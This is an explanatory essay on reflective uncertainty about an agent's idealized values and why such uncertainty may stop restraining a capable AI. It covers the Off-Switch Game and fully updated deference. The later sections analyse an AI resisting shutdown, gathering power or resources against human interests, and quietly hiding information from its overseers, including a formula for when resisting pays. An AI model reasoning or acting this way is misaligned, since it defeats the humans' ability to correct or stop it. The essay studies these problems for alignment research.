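# How growing capability can end an agent's uncertainty about its own idealized values

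## What are an agent's idealized values, and how can it be uncertain about them?

Idealizing subjectivism is a position in metaethics, the branch of philosophy that studies what evaluative claims are about and what, if anything, makes them true. It holds that something is valuable relative to an agent because the agent would value it after a suitable idealization procedure, such as learning every relevant fact or reflecting for a very long time. The values the agent would then hold are its idealized values. Its present wants are an imperfect guide to these values, so it may not know what they are, a condition called reflective value uncertainty.

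An agent that does not know where its reflection would lead has a reason to wait, hedge or defer before doing anything drastic and irreversible. If it grew capable enough, it might end this ignorance by computing the result of its reflection, or by changing itself so that one answer became true. How much reason for restraint would then remain depends partly on what the agent was unsure of to begin with, which could be any of several things.

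### The definition and its purpose

In *On the limits of idealized values* (2021), the philosopher Joe Carlsmith sets out the view that a thing X has intrinsic value relative to an agent A if and only if, and because, A would hold certain evaluative attitudes toward X after some idealization procedure. Evaluative attitudes include judgments, desires, commitments and plans. "Relative to A" means that the value gives A, but not necessarily anyone else, reasons to act.

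The words "and because" distinguish subjectivism from realism about value, the view that things are good or bad whatever anyone's attitude to them. A realist could accept the rest of the definition. If cruelty is bad in itself, an agent with full information would know this and might condemn cruelty for that reason. The agent's idealized attitudes would then match the values without creating them. Carlsmith's subjectivist holds instead that the value exists because of the attitudes. Subjectivism is compatible even with universal agreement among idealized agents, provided that their agreement explains the value and not the other way round.

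People adopt the view partly because they doubt that value is a brute feature of the world, and partly because they accept an idea associated with David Hume, that facts can show an agent the means to its ends but cannot supply the ends. A drawback is that the definition allows for an agent whose idealized values are perfectly coherent and favour suffering, and suffering would be valuable relative to that agent. Carlsmith concedes that some cases of this sort follow directly from the view.

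The reason to idealize an agent's values, instead of letting its actual wants settle what is valuable for it, is that people seem able to be wrong about what to value. Carlsmith's cases show several ways this can happen. Alfred wants his puppy to be happy, but he doesn't know that it is a simple robot without consciousness. If he knew, he would stop caring about its happiness. Cindy is an average utilitarian, who tries to raise the average level of well-being. She hasn't noticed that in a world where everyone is in agony, her principle favors adding people in slightly milder agony. If she had seen implications like this, she would have switched to raising the total. Denny is inclined to buy a $10,000 grand piano, although he knows that giving the money to the Against Malaria Foundation would save more than one life in expectation. If he pictured those lives vividly, he would want to give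 the money away.

Only Alfred has made a plain mistake about means. He wants a conscious animal to be happy, but no conscious animal is there. Idealizing Cindy's and Denny's values requires favouring some of their attitudes over others, namely Cindy's reactions to particular cases over her principle, and Denny's response to a vivid picture over his response to a number. Carlsmith observes that most of the examples that make the view attractive are messy in this way. They also call for a different kind of inquiry. Alfred could find his mistake by opening up the robot, but Cindy could find hers only by doing the philosophy or predicting where it would take her.

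Philosophers had worked out versions of this idea decades earlier. In *A Theory of the Good and the Right* (1979), Richard Brandt counted a desire as rational if it would survive "cognitive psychotherapy", in which a person repeatedly confronts the desire with the relevant information, as vividly as possible. In *Dispositional theories of value*, an essay from 1989, Lewis (1999) proposed that something is a value if and only if we would be disposed to value it under ideal conditions. Nolan (2021), in *What Would Lewis Do?*, explains that for Lewis, to value a thing is to desire to desire it, and the ideal conditions are those of imaginative acquaintance with it. Who "we" are depends on how widely people share the disposition, and in the limiting case "we" means only the speaker. In *Facts, Values, and Norms*, a collection that opens with his 1986 essay "Moral Realism", Railton (2003) imagines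 a person A and A+, the same person with complete and vivid knowledge of himself and his surroundings and no defect of instrumental reasoning. He asks what A+ would want A to want in A's actual situation. In Railton's example, Lonnie, a traveller who feels ill abroad, craves milk. Lonnie-Plus knows that Lonnie is dehydrated and that milk would make him worse, so he would want Lonnie to want clear fluids.

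Railton nonetheless calls himself a realist, which the "because" clause allows. On his account, facts about Lonnie's body and circumstances make clear fluids good for him. Lonnie-Plus's wants follow from those facts and do not make the fluids good. Railton is also analysing a person's own good at this stage, and he treats moral rightness separately. His account is therefore closely related to idealizing subjectivism but not an instance of it.

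### Agents that need idealizing and agents that do not

Some agents would not need idealization to determine what they value. Carlsmith's example is Clippy, an imaginary robot bent on making paperclips. Suppose that Clippy's programmers wrote its goal into a specific part of its architecture as a utility function, a rule that gives each outcome a number, higher for better. Clippy's choices would reveal the function, but anyone could also learn what Clippy values by reading the function directly. An engineer could make Clippy far more knowledgeable while checking that the function stayed the same. Idealization would then improve Clippy's choice of means without helping to determine its ends.

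Carlsmith assumes that humans have no such slot for their values, though he allows that someone might dispute this. Their beliefs, feelings, principles and habits of thought are tangled together, and some of them conflict. We also can't simply require that idealization leave a person's values unchanged, because on this view reflection has to determine what those values are, as the programmers did for Clippy.

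For example, a steward might have long-term charge of a group of settlements, each with its own language, festivals and way of bringing up children. The steward cares how well the inhabitants' lives go. It is also reluctant to see an old festival lapse or a dialect die out, even when it is confident that nobody would be worse off. It does not know whether this reluctance would survive full reflection. If it did, the steward would value variety and tradition for their own sake, alongside welfare. But the reluctance might turn out to have been a habit, or a rough proxy for welfare that the steward would drop once it saw where the proxy was inaccurate.

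The steward is unsure whether tradition would have any weight of its own after idealization. This differs from a conflict between values, where an agent knows it values both welfare and tradition and has trouble only in trading one against the other.

### Four things the steward may not know

Part of its uncertainty may be about ordinary facts, such as whether people who lose their first language grow lonelier or whether a common school system would make them richer. A steward that cared only about welfare would still want to know these things, and it might preserve every dialect until it did. Uncertainty about facts can even look like uncertainty about what to value. An agent could have an explicit utility function on which old customs matter only if the settlements' founders asked for them to be preserved. Such an agent would be unsure how to rank a world with the customs against a world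 without them, but only because it didn't know what the founders had asked for, which it might learn from the archive.

Now suppose that the steward has all such facts, and that the only idealization procedure that counts is a thousand years of reflection by a copy of the steward, with a specified library and specified rules for resolving its disagreements with itself. The starting point and the rules together fix the output, but the steward does not know what it is because nobody has carried out the procedure. Its uncertainty is now logical uncertainty, the kind a person has about the product of two long numbers before multiplying them. The steward needs no more evidence about the world, only the result of the calculation. Carlsmith describes a hopeful picture in which all uncertainty about one's values is logical, because each person is already running a computation for working out what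 to value and the idealization merely completes it. He doubts that most people have anything so definite under way, since their choices about how to reflect may vary with the weather, with breakfast or with the order in which they read certain books.

That doubt is about the assumption that only one procedure counts. Without that assumption, the steward might learn that it would end up valuing only welfare if it began its reflection with moral theory, but would value tradition as well if it began by living in the settlements for ten years. It would know both results and still not know which, if either, had authority over it. More calculation of the same sort would not help, and whether anything else could is disputed. Perhaps no fact about the steward favours either course. Its values would then be under-defined, meaning that no fact about the agent picks out a unique idealized answer. The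 steward could not be ignorant of the answer to "which values are really mine?" because there would be none.

Finally, the steward may be unsure whether idealizing subjectivism is true. Wei Dai's *Six Plausible Meta-Ethical Alternatives* lists six positions without settling on one. On two of them, there are facts about what everyone should value, whether or not those facts fully govern what intelligent beings do. If either is true, the steward could know its own psychology perfectly and still be wrong about tradition, because the answer would not depend on its psychology. On the third, no such facts exist, but there are facts about how to turn emotions, drives and circular preferences into a coherent set of preferences. The steward could largely work out from those facts which procedure counts.

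The remaining three possibilities include no such help. In the first, each individual's reflection converges, so a person can reasonably call the result their real values. The steward's uncertainty comes closest to being purely logical in this case. In the second, reflection diverges, and drinking a cup of coffee beforehand may be enough to change where it ends. Agents that are already rational could still call their utility functions their real values. This has the odd result that Clippy, but not the steward, would have real values. The last and bleakest possibility is that there are no normative facts at all, including facts about what is rational.

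An actual agent would probably be uncertain in all four ways at once, and they interact. For instance, what a long reflection would produce depends on the facts fed into it, so logical uncertainty rarely occurs alone. The distinctions still matter because different things reduce each kind of uncertainty. Observation can reduce factual ignorance and computation can reduce logical uncertainty, but it is much less clear what would reduce the other two.

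### Moral uncertainty without moral facts

People who doubt that there are objective moral truths often still describe themselves as morally uncertain, which raises the question of what they are uncertain about. Gloor (2022) thinks this question arises for more people than one might expect. *Moral Uncertainty and Moral Realism Are in Tension* argues that someone who cannot see the moral truth clearly is badly placed to be confident that there is such a truth about contested matters, such as how to compare outcomes with different numbers of people. So the morally uncertain should give serious weight to anti-realism, the denial that moral truths hold independently of anyone's standpoint.

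One could object that early mathematicians and chemists rightly believed in a subject matter they barely understood. Gloor replies that mathematics and chemistry have accepted methods for deciding what counts as knowledge, while moral philosophy has none. This reply does not seem to refute realism, since the lack of an agreed method does not show that there is nothing to find. But the positive proposal that follows does not depend on the reply, because even a convinced realist can be ignorant of what reflection would lead them to value.

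Gloor's *The “Moral Uncertainty” Rabbit Hole, Fully Excavated*, the last essay in the sequence, proposes that an anti-realist can be uncertain about what they would value if they were "perfectly wise and informed". They can be right or wrong about this even if there are no moral facts beyond the agent. They can also treat some changes of mind as progress. If the steward heard an argument and gave up its attachment to tradition, it could conclude that it had learned something about its values. Without this view, it might have to conclude that it had failed to protect them.

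"Perfectly wise and informed" is vague, so Gloor makes it concrete by describing what a person would do to reach that state. What he calls a reflection procedure consists of an environment, which supplies the options, and a strategy, which is how the person uses them. His favourite environment is a comfortable retreat with a superintelligent AI adviser that is as neutral as possible. The person may run simulations in which copies of themselves live other lives, or meet the same philosophers in a different order, and the copies then write up what they have learned. The steward could have one copy grow up in a settlement and another start with the theory of welfare, and then compare their reports. The procedure ends when the person, or a copy they chose to trust, hands over a precise specification of values.

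Gloor does not think this covers everything people have meant by moral uncertainty. He would replace the broad term with three narrower ideas: deferring to reflection because one is unsure of one's idealized values, having under-defined values, and being uncertain about metaethics itself. The last can include a wager on realism, in which a person acts as though moral realism were true because they think their actions would matter less if it were false. Deferring to reflection makes sense whether or not moral realism is true. If there is an objective morality, careful reflection is presumably an agent's best chance of tracking it, and if there is none, the outcome still matters to the agent.

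How far an anti-realist can still speak of uncertainty about idealized values depends on how reflection would go. If the steward's copies each reflected and confidently reached different values, there would be no single set of idealized values for the steward to have been uncertain about. Gloor accepts this. He thinks idealized values lie somewhere between values already there to be discovered and values a person must actively create, so the anti-realist can speak of uncertainty only to a degree.

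### Two routes out of the uncertainty

Nobody can yet carry out a procedure like Gloor's, but people can narrow their guesses by thinking about where it would probably lead. This is worth the effort when greater clarity about their values matters more than the delay. A much more capable agent could do more.

The steward might become able to compute the answer by simulating its own long reflection, or by proving something about where that reflection would end, without living through it. If the result were that it would value welfare alone, the steward would learn that it would have outgrown its fondness for the old festivals, and that this had been true all along. Its knowledge would have changed, but the starting point of its reflection would not. This works only if some procedure counts as defining the steward's idealized values and that procedure has a single output.

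The steward could also settle the matter by changing itself. It might delete its reluctance to see a dialect disappear, or strengthen that reluctance until no argument could shift it. Any later reflection would start from the altered steward, which could foresee the outcome because it had arranged it. It might then be as confident about its idealized values as if it had computed them. But without the change, its reflection might have led to the opposite answer.

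## How does that uncertainty hold an agent back?

Until it takes one of those routes, the steward has to act without knowing its idealized values. It can put off a decision until it has reflected, look for an option that does reasonably well whatever it would conclude on reflection, or let other people decide if their judgment is good evidence of what it would conclude. All three are forms of restraint, but they depend on different assumptions, so an agent may have good reason for only one of them.

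### Waiting

Suppose the steward is considering whether to close the settlements' own schools and teach every child in one common language. The dialects would die out within a few generations, and nobody could bring them back. Let u be the value of this act by the steward's idealized values, on a scale where leaving the schools alone is worth 0. The steward doesn't know u, but its beliefs about u follow a normal distribution (a bell curve) with mean m and standard deviation s. The mean is its best estimate of u, and the standard deviation measures how far off that estimate is likely to be.

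Acting now is worth m in expectation. The steward could instead reflect first, at a cost c, and learn u. It would then close the schools only if u were positive. The expected value of this plan is

m·Φ(m/s) + s·φ(m/s) − c.

Here φ(x) is the height at x of the bell curve with mean 0 and standard deviation 1, and Φ(x) is the area under that curve to the left of x. Φ(m/s) is therefore the probability that u is positive, which is also the probability that the steward goes ahead. In the cases where it goes ahead, u averages more than m, because the steward has dropped the cases where u is negative. The first term is what the benefit would be if that average were only m, and the second term is the extra benefit from the higher average.

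When m is positive, subtracting m and leaving out the cost gives the gain from reflecting first, s·φ(m/s) − m·Φ(−m/s). This is the probability that the act is bad, multiplied by how bad it would be on average if it were. The formula is what decision analysts call the unit normal loss integral, multiplied by s. *Closed-Form Solution of the Unit Normal Loss Integral in 2 Dimensions* (Lee, Gustafson and Sadatsafavi, 2023) traces the integral to work by Raiffa and Schlaifer in the 1960s.

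With m = 1, the gain depends heavily on s:

| s | Chance that the act is bad | Average loss if it is bad | Gain from reflecting first | Choice if c = 0.05 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 37% | 2.1 | 0.76 | Wait |
| 1 | 16% | 0.53 | 0.08 | Wait |
| 0.5 | 2% | 0.19 | 0.004 | Act |

The steward's best estimate is the same in every row. At a cost of 0.05, it should wait if s is above about 0.85 and act if s is lower.

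However, a large s does not always favour waiting. *A guide to value of information methods for prioritising research* explains that information has value only if it changes the decision. If m were 10 and s were 3, the steward would be as uncertain about the exact value of u as in the first row of the table, but reflection would gain it only about 0.0003 because it would almost certainly close the schools anyway.

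In the model, the steward can close the schools later but can't undo the closure. If it could bring the dialects back without losing anything, it might as well close the schools now, reflect, and reverse the decision if necessary. If the chance to close them were about to disappear, leaving them open would be just as final as closing them, so waiting would amount to choosing to leave them open. Waiting can also do a lot of harm, since another generation of children might grow up unable to work outside their own valley.

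For waiting to be worthwhile, reflection must also be able to reduce the steward's uncertainty. Arbital's *Moral uncertainty* describes an agent whose utility function depends on how a coin landed inside a sealed box that explosives later destroyed. If the agent thinks it can never find out how the coin landed, it has no reason to wait and will behave as if it had a single, certain utility function, the average of the two possibilities. In many real cases, reflection would resolve only some of the uncertainty. If s were 1 and the steward's reflection could resolve only half the variance in u, the gain would fall from 0.08 to about 0.025, and the steward should act now if waiting would lose 0.05.

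The basic pattern holds even when the agent learns the answer gradually. *Optimality of delayed reward attainment under uncertainty* (2026) considers a choice between two rewards, where the decision maker has to estimate the value of one from a series of noisy observations. Delaying is often best when the rewards are hard to tell apart and further observations are easy to get.

I. J. Good proved a more general result in 1967. Neth (2025) explains in *Off-Switching Not Guaranteed* that an agent that maximizes expected utility can never expect to do worse by learning something before it chooses, if certain conditions hold. The learning must be free and leave the agent's options and utility function unchanged, and the agent must be certain that it will update its beliefs correctly. Neth doubts that real agents would meet these conditions. An agent that gives extra weight to worst cases may refuse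 free information because it could be misleading. An agent that isn't sure it will update correctly may also do better to refuse.

This second worry seems particularly serious when the agent learns by reflecting on its values. If the steward had seen other agents argue themselves into absurd positions, it might reasonably fear that a long course of moral philosophy would damage its judgment. It would then have little reason to wait for its own conclusions, even though it was uncertain about its idealized values.

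The case for waiting is strongest when the choice is all or nothing. If the steward can close some schools now and decide about the others later, expecting to learn more is not always a reason to do less that is irreversible in the meantime. Economists call doing less for this reason the precautionary effect, and *Preferences Yielding the "Precautionary Effect"* (2009) concludes that the preferences which produce it for every possible source of information seem to belong to a restricted class.

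### Hedging across candidate values

An agent can hedge even if it will never learn its idealized values. Suppose the steward gives 60% probability to valuing only welfare and 40% to valuing both welfare and tradition. It can close the schools, leave them alone, or have them teach the common language alongside the dialect. If only welfare matters, closing the schools is worth 10 and teaching both languages is worth 8. If tradition matters too, closing the schools is worth −20 and teaching both languages is worth 3. Leaving the schools alone is worth 0 either way.

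The expected value of closing the schools is −2, and that of teaching both languages is 6. On the more probable candidate, teaching both is slightly worse than closing the schools, but it avoids a large loss on the other. A steward that acted only on the more probable candidate would close the schools. *Making decisions under moral uncertainty* criticizes that rule, known as My Favourite Theory, because it ignores the stakes. A theory with 51% probability would prevail over one with 49%, even if the choice mattered a thousand times more according to the less probable theory.

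To hedge this way, the agent must compare amounts of value across the candidates. If the steward divided all the second candidate's numbers by ten, that candidate would still rank the options in the same order, but closing the schools would now have the highest expected value, 5.2 against 4.92 for teaching both languages. The steward could not work out which scale was right by looking at each candidate separately.

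Tarsney's *Rationality and Moral Risk* (2017) proposes that the content of rival moral theories, including the metaethical claims behind their value assignments, should determine how an agent compares them. Candidates for a single agent's idealized values might be easier to compare than theories with nothing in common, since they are all guesses about the same agent's attitudes. Still, the steward that would come to love tradition and the steward that would not may have no shared unit for measuring what they care about.

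Hedging can also give far too much influence to improbable candidates. If the steward gave a one-in-a-million chance to values on which the loss of a dialect was worth −100 million, that candidate alone would lower the expected value of closing the schools by 100, outweighing everything the steward thought likely. *Expected Choiceworthiness and Fanaticism* (Baker, 2024) discusses this problem for the view that one should maximize expected value across moral theories. Baker considers several responses, including limits on how much value a theory can assign and attitudes to risk that depart from simple averaging.

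### Deferring and the Off-Switch Game

*The Off-Switch Game* (Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues, 2016) is the best-known formal account of deferring. It describes a robot that wants to do what is best by a human's utility function but does not know how much she would value a certain act. The robot can act without her permission, switch itself off, or propose the act and wait for her to either allow it or switch the robot off. Being off is worth 0. She knows what the act is worth to her, so if she is rational she will allow it only when its value is not negative.

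Neth explains the game with an example from the computer scientist Stuart Russell, one of its inventors. A robot called Rob is deciding whether to book an expensive hotel for Alice. Rob thinks the booking's value to her is equally likely to be anything from −40 to 60. Booking without asking is worth 10 on average. If Rob asks, there is a 60% chance that Alice will agree, and the booking is worth 30 on average when she does, so asking is worth 18 on average.

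Hadfield-Menell and colleagues proved that the robot never expects to lose by letting a rational human decide, and that it expects to gain if it thinks the act could turn out either good or bad for her. The math is the same as in the waiting model, with the human's answer replacing the result of reflection. If the robot's beliefs follow a normal distribution, its gain from deferring is the same s·φ(m/s) − m·Φ(−m/s), with no cost to subtract. But Garber, Subramani and colleagues (2024) note in *The Partially Observable Off-Switch Game* that the original game's main results hold only if human feedback is free.

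The human's answer must also depend on what the act is worth to her. If the robot thought she pressed the switch at random, it would have no reason to leave the switch working. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues give the example of a driverless car taking a toddler to preschool. The car knows fairly well what it should do, and the toddler would be a poor judge of its driving, so the car should not offer the child an off switch. *A Game-Theoretic Analysis of The Off-Switch Game* (Wängberg, Böörs and colleagues, 2017) extended the model to any beliefs the robot might have about the act and about the human's reliability. Whether the robot should defer depends on how confident it is in its own judgment and in the human's.

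Small doubts about the human can be enough to stop a confident robot from deferring. In another of Neth's cases, Rob thinks the hotel's value is somewhere between −10 and 90. Booking it outright is worth 40, and asking Alice first is worth 40.5 if her answer is sure to match her preference. But she might be lying or deceiving herself, or Rob might mishear her. If the chance that her answer misleads him is more than about 1.2%, Rob should book without asking.

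This is consistent with Good's theorem, because deferring is different from learning. On Good's assumptions, Rob would never expect to do worse by listening to Alice's answer and then deciding for itself. But if Rob defers, it gives up the option of booking the hotel after she says no, and that option has value to a robot that thinks her "no" might be a mistake. Neth calls it "cold comfort" that such a robot would still listen to people, since it might then ignore them.

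The robot may also know things that the human doesn't. In one of Garber and colleagues' examples, an assistant has code that will delete a user's files. It can see whether the code was written for the old or the new version of her operating system, but only she knows which version she has. If the assistant lets her decide every time, the average payoff is 1. It can raise this to 1.75 by running code for the old version without asking and asking only about code for the new version, which would crash a computer running the old one. An assistant that observed everything she observed would never need to ask.

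Garber and colleagues found that an assistant can have less reason to defer when the human knows more, and also when the assistant itself knows less. Telling the human more therefore won't necessarily make the assistant more deferential.

### Deferring about one's own idealized values

In the Off-Switch Game, the robot is trying to satisfy the human's preferences, so Alice's hating the hotel would itself make the booking bad. The steward is instead trying to find out what it would value after its own reflection. For this purpose, other people's objections count only so far as they are evidence of what it would then value.

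Objections from the settlements' inhabitants could be good evidence about the steward's idealized values. The inhabitants may know that children who lose the dialect can no longer talk to their grandparents, or they may have thought of an argument that the steward has missed. If people who began with an outlook like the steward's still cared about the dialects after many years of thought, the steward could expect to care about them too. But if someone objected only because she loved her own dialect, in a way that the steward would never come to share, her objection would not be evidence about its idealized values, however strongly she felt.

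Suppose that closing the schools has an 80% chance of being worth 10 by the steward's idealized values and a 20% chance of being worth −20, so acting now is worth 4 on average. The steward could instead let a council of elders decide. If the council would approve the plan 70% of the time when it was good by those values and 20% of the time when it was bad, deferring would be worth 4.8. But the elders might vote purely on their own attachments and approve 30% of the time in either case. Deferring would then be worth only 1.2, even if the elders were right about what they themselves valued, and the steward should go ahead without consulting them.

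An objection could matter in other ways. If the steward already knew that its idealized values included respect for people's choices about their own lives, the elders' opposition would directly make the plan worse. But the steward would then hold back because of what it knew about its values, even if it had no doubts left. If there are moral facts that hold for everyone, the elders' opposition might also be evidence about them, just as one scientist's opinion can be evidence for another.

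An agent can also defer on some questions and not others. *Deference Done Better* (Dorst, Levinstein and colleagues, 2021) defines deferring to an expert as preferring to make decisions with the expert's opinions instead of one's own. In the paper's example, people defer to a weather forecaster about tomorrow's weather but not about whether to throw out last week's bananas. The steward could defer to the inhabitants about how losing a language affects a family without deferring to them about whether tradition matters for its own sake.

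Even when other people know more, it may be best to combine their judgment with one's own. In an example from *Local Trust*, Alice is clearly the better weather forecaster, but someone who hears her put the chance of an event at 75% might reasonably settle on 70%. In the same way, the elders could change the steward's mind without having a veto.

The steward could learn from what others do as well as from what they say. If other stewards faced the same decision, it could wait and see what they chose. According to *Information Cascades and Social Learning* (2021), this makes delay valuable when a choice is irreversible, but it can also lead to too much delay, because whoever acts early informs the others and gets nothing in return. The steward could learn about its own values from the others' choices only if their values resembled its own.

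Hadfield-Menell and colleagues acknowledge that in their game the human is the robot's only source of information about its objective. If there were another, the robot might disable its off switch, learn what it needed elsewhere, and then decide for itself. An agent that is unsure of its idealized values has at least one other possible source, its own reflection. Its reason to defer weakens as that source improves and disappears once the agent has learned all it can, a problem known as fully updated deference.

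### Gathering resources and keeping options open

So far, uncertainty has given the steward reasons to do less. Wei Dai, a computer engineer who has long written about decision theory and AI safety, argues that it can also be a reason to acquire more. In *A conflict between AI alignment and philosophical competence*, posted in December 2025, he recommends that people who are highly uncertain about morality pursue "option value maximization". That means building up resources useful for many purposes, to spend once they have solved moral philosophy, and trying to avoid moral catastrophes in the meantime.

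Dai thinks a philosophically competent AI should reason the same way on its own behalf. If an agent's real values are the ones it would reach through reflection, then the AI's real values are the ones it would reach itself, and it can't be sure that these match any human's. If moral realism is true, the AI still can't safely assume that it ought to serve humans, since they may be wrong about what morality requires. Dai concludes that such an AI should keep its own options open "rather than blindly serve human interests". He presents this as a recent realization and says he is still uncertain about its implications.

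The waiting model supports part of this argument. Suppose that, before reflecting, the steward could get enough resources to double the scale of its plan, which would double u. With m = 1 and s = 3, being able to reflect and then choose is worth about 1.76 before costs, so doubling the scale would add another 1.76. With s = 0.5, it would add only about 1.00. The steward's best estimate of u is the same in both cases, but the resources are worth more to the less certain steward because it can use them if the plan turns out very well and leave them unused if the plan turns out badly.

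Turner, Saxena and Tadepalli (2022), in *Formalizing the Problem of Side Effect Regularization*, proved a more general result about an agent that will learn its objective later. Until then, its best policy balances its expected reward, averaged across its possible objectives, with its ability to pursue whichever objective turns out to be right. They compare the agent to a restaurant that prepares for a range of orders before any customers arrive. As the wait to learn the objective grows, this ability matters less, and in the limit, maximizing the average reward is optimal.

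*Optimal Policies Tend to Seek Power* (2019) calls its measure of this ability POWER and defines it in terms of how well an agent could do, on average, across many different goals. By this measure, an agent that tries to keep as many options open as it can is seeking power. Turner and colleagues warn that this could be a bad policy for an agent that shares its environment with people, because the agent might stop them from correcting it. The steward could keep more of its own options open by taking control of the settlements' land and councils, but that would leave the inhabitants with fewer.

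The steward's uncertainty may still limit how it acquires things. Stocking an archive or saving money would be harmless on most candidates for its idealized values. Seizing the councils would be drastic, perhaps irreversible, and terrible on some of those candidates. The arguments for waiting and hedging would therefore apply to it as they do to closing the schools, and Dai's advice to avoid moral catastrophes also counts against it. But these arguments would not protect the inhabitants if the steward were confident that it would not condemn the seizure on reflection. Uncertainty about its other values would then give it a reason to take control.

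A commenter on Dai's post questions whether the agent that does the philosophy must also be the one that acquires the resources. One system could do philosophical research with no interests of its own to protect, another could use that research to plan strategy for a human institution, and others could simply follow instructions. The commenter isn't sure this would remove the conflict. The 2024 essay *Decomposing Agency* develops the same idea by separating an agent's goals from its understanding of its situation, its planning and its capacity to act. A doctor treating a patient in a coma, for example, plans and acts, but works from the patient's wishes.

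This reply challenges Dai's explicit assumption that an AI's philosophical beliefs can influence its motivations. If they could not, the research system might not start gathering resources for itself even if it concluded that everyone should be uncertain about their values. But the decision theory would still apply to whoever supplied the goals. An institution unsure of its idealized values could have the same reason to gather resources, and its strategic systems might help it do so very effectively.

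The separation might also be hard to maintain. *Decomposing Agency* acknowledges that developers may struggle to build a strong general-purpose planner without accidentally giving it goals of its own. If that planner could also reflect on those goals and doubt them, Dai's argument would apply again.

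## What happens to the restraint once the agent can find out the answer?

An agent that defers because other people know more about its goal also has a reason to find out what they know. Once it has learned all it can, it no longer has that reason to defer, and it may stop deferring sooner if it foresees this. This is called the problem of fully updated deference. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit that studies risks from advanced AI, raised it as an objection to a proposal by Stuart Russell's group at Berkeley to make AI systems safe by leaving them uncertain about what humans want. The argument was about a robot trying to serve humans, but most of it also applies to an agent trying to discover its own idealized values.

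### Deferring, acting and learning first

Suppose an AI is unsure which of three utility functions is right and gives each a probability of one third. Each function rates outcomes from 0 to 1, where 1 is the best the AI could achieve by pursuing that function alone. The humans know which function is right, but they are less capable than the AI and would reach only 0.7 on their own.

| Option | U₁ is right | U₂ is right | U₃ is right | Average |
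|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pursue U₁ now | 1 | 0.2 | 0.2 | 0.47 |
| Choose a compromise now | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| Let the humans switch it off and take over | 0.7 | 0.7 | 0.7 | 0.7 |
| Learn which function is right, then pursue it | 0.99 | 0.99 | 0.99 | 0.99 |

If the AI had to choose between acting now and deferring, it should defer. The case for deferring gets stronger as the number of candidates grows, as the blogger Scott Alexander explains in *CHAI, Assistance Games, And Fully-Updated Deference* (2022). With two candidates that have nothing in common, a guess scores 0.5 on average, so deferring to the humans has to score more than 0.5 to be better. With 100,000 such candidates, it has to score only more than 0.00001. But learning first scores 0.99 however many candidates there are, if it lowers the score by the same small amount each time.

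Alexander illustrates this with an AI that wants to fill the universe with paperclips in humans' favorite color. When the humans try to shut it down, they point out that it doesn't yet know the color. It asks them, they say red, and it kills them and makes red paperclips. This AI cares about only a trivial part of what humans want, but the story shows that an AI can use what humans know without leaving them in control.

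The AI can learn even from an attempt to shut it down, without obeying. If it had begun to pursue U₁ and saw its programmers running to switch it off, it could conclude that U₁ was wrong, divide its confidence between U₂ and U₃, and keep investigating.

One can't easily block this by making the AI believe that it can't learn the right function by watching people, because it has a reason to defer only if it thinks that what people do depends on which function is right, and in that case their behavior is evidence. There is a small exception, since people may act well on knowledge that they can't put into words, or that shows in their behavior only over many years. The AI could then get 0.7 by deferring long before it could get 0.99 by learning. The better it became at drawing conclusions from behavior, the shorter this delay would be.

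### Resisting before the answer is known

The AI has a reason to resist being switched off even before it has finished learning, because being switched off would stop it from learning. If the programmers try to switch it off while it still thinks all three functions are equally likely, letting them is worth 0.7, while stopping them, learning the answer and acting on it later is worth 0.99. So the AI would resist, even though it would rather be off than act on its present beliefs. In an exchange that Alexander reproduces, MIRI's Eliezer Yudkowsky says that an AI which foresees having all the available evidence "will act to defend itself now".

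If a failed attempt to resist would leave the humans in charge and lower the outcome by k, the AI should resist only if its chance of success is above k/(0.29 + k). That is about 51% when k is 0.3 and 26% when k is 0.1. A weak AI might therefore comply because it expected to lose, and stop complying as it grew stronger. The AI could also resist quietly. *Corrigibility Transformation* (2025) notes that an agent may hide information that would prompt people to change its goals, which could lower the outcome much less than a fight would.

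The figure of 0.7 is based on the humans carrying on alone after the shutdown, but they might well repair the AI and restart it. If the repaired AI would pursue the right function, being switched off could be worth 0.98, and with k at 0.1 the original AI would need a 91% chance of success to make resisting worthwhile. This should reassure the humans only if the AI expects its successor to pursue the same target. If it expected the programmers to replace its whole way of working out what to value, it would not have this reason to welcome the repair.

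### Would the AI be wrong to resist?

A defender of uncertainty about values can object that none of this is a problem if the right function is among the AI's candidates. The AI resists because it believes a shutdown would be bad by the humans' own values. Either it is right and the humans were about to make a mistake, or it has made an ordinary error, which a more capable AI should make less often.

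The Off-Switch Game supports part of this objection. A rational human who understood the AI's plan would not press the switch if letting the AI learn and act was worth 0.99 to her and stopping it was worth 0.7. If she did press it, the AI should conclude that its plan was worse than it had thought. It would make sense for the AI to resist only if the humans were misjudging the plan or the AI was pursuing something other than what they value.

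In his exchange with Yudkowsky, Russell treats "do nothing, keep observing" as one more act that the AI can propose. If the AI isn't certain that the humans would allow this, perhaps because it is using scarce resources or blocking a railway line, Russell says it should ask. He doesn't see a problem with observing if it is guaranteed to be harmless.

An AI can be wrong about human values without being wrong about anything else. Its designers have to give it a prior (the probabilities it starts with) and a rule for inferring people's values from their behavior. Alexander mentions that he spent a day writing and deleting drafts while frowning and cursing his keyboard. An AI that took all behavior as a sign of what someone wants might conclude that he values deleting drafts and cursing. More evidence of the same kind would make it more confident in that conclusion, and it could still predict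 his behavior very well. So even if designers make an AI uncertain about values, they still have to find a learning rule that eventually gives the right answer.

Neth reaches a similar conclusion about the Off-Switch Game. If people's signals can mislead the robot, whether it defers depends on its prior. Getting that prior right is presumably as hard as writing down human preferences correctly, and part of the game's appeal was that nobody would need to do that. In his example, a robot is so confident in a plan to stop climate change that it goes ahead without asking, even though the plan would also turn the sky permanently orange.

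This is mainly a problem for the end of the learning process. If that is a long way off, uncertainty could keep an AI cautious for a useful period while its designers improve the rule. An AI that thought it had finished learning could also be surprised. Suppose it gave odds of a billion to one against people having a well-founded fear of its plan, then saw about 30 bits of evidence that they did, enough to make the odds roughly even. It should suspect that the right utility function was never on its list. But it can do this only if it has kept some probability for functions it hasn't thought of. Even then, people would be changing its mind by giving it evidence, and would have no authority to stop it.

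### Does it matter if the values are nearly right?

Russell also argues that an AI could stop deferring without doing much harm. If its final utility function were slightly wrong, so that people got 99.9% of what a perfect one would give them, they would probably still do far better than they could by themselves. Yudkowsky replies that any rule anyone now knows how to state would lead to values so far from human ones that pursuing them would destroy everything people care about. He adds that even a perfect rule would not produce an AI that lets people correct it, though the AI could safely be left in charge. Alexander thinks the crux is whether the AI could end up with a wrong model of human values that nobody could correct.

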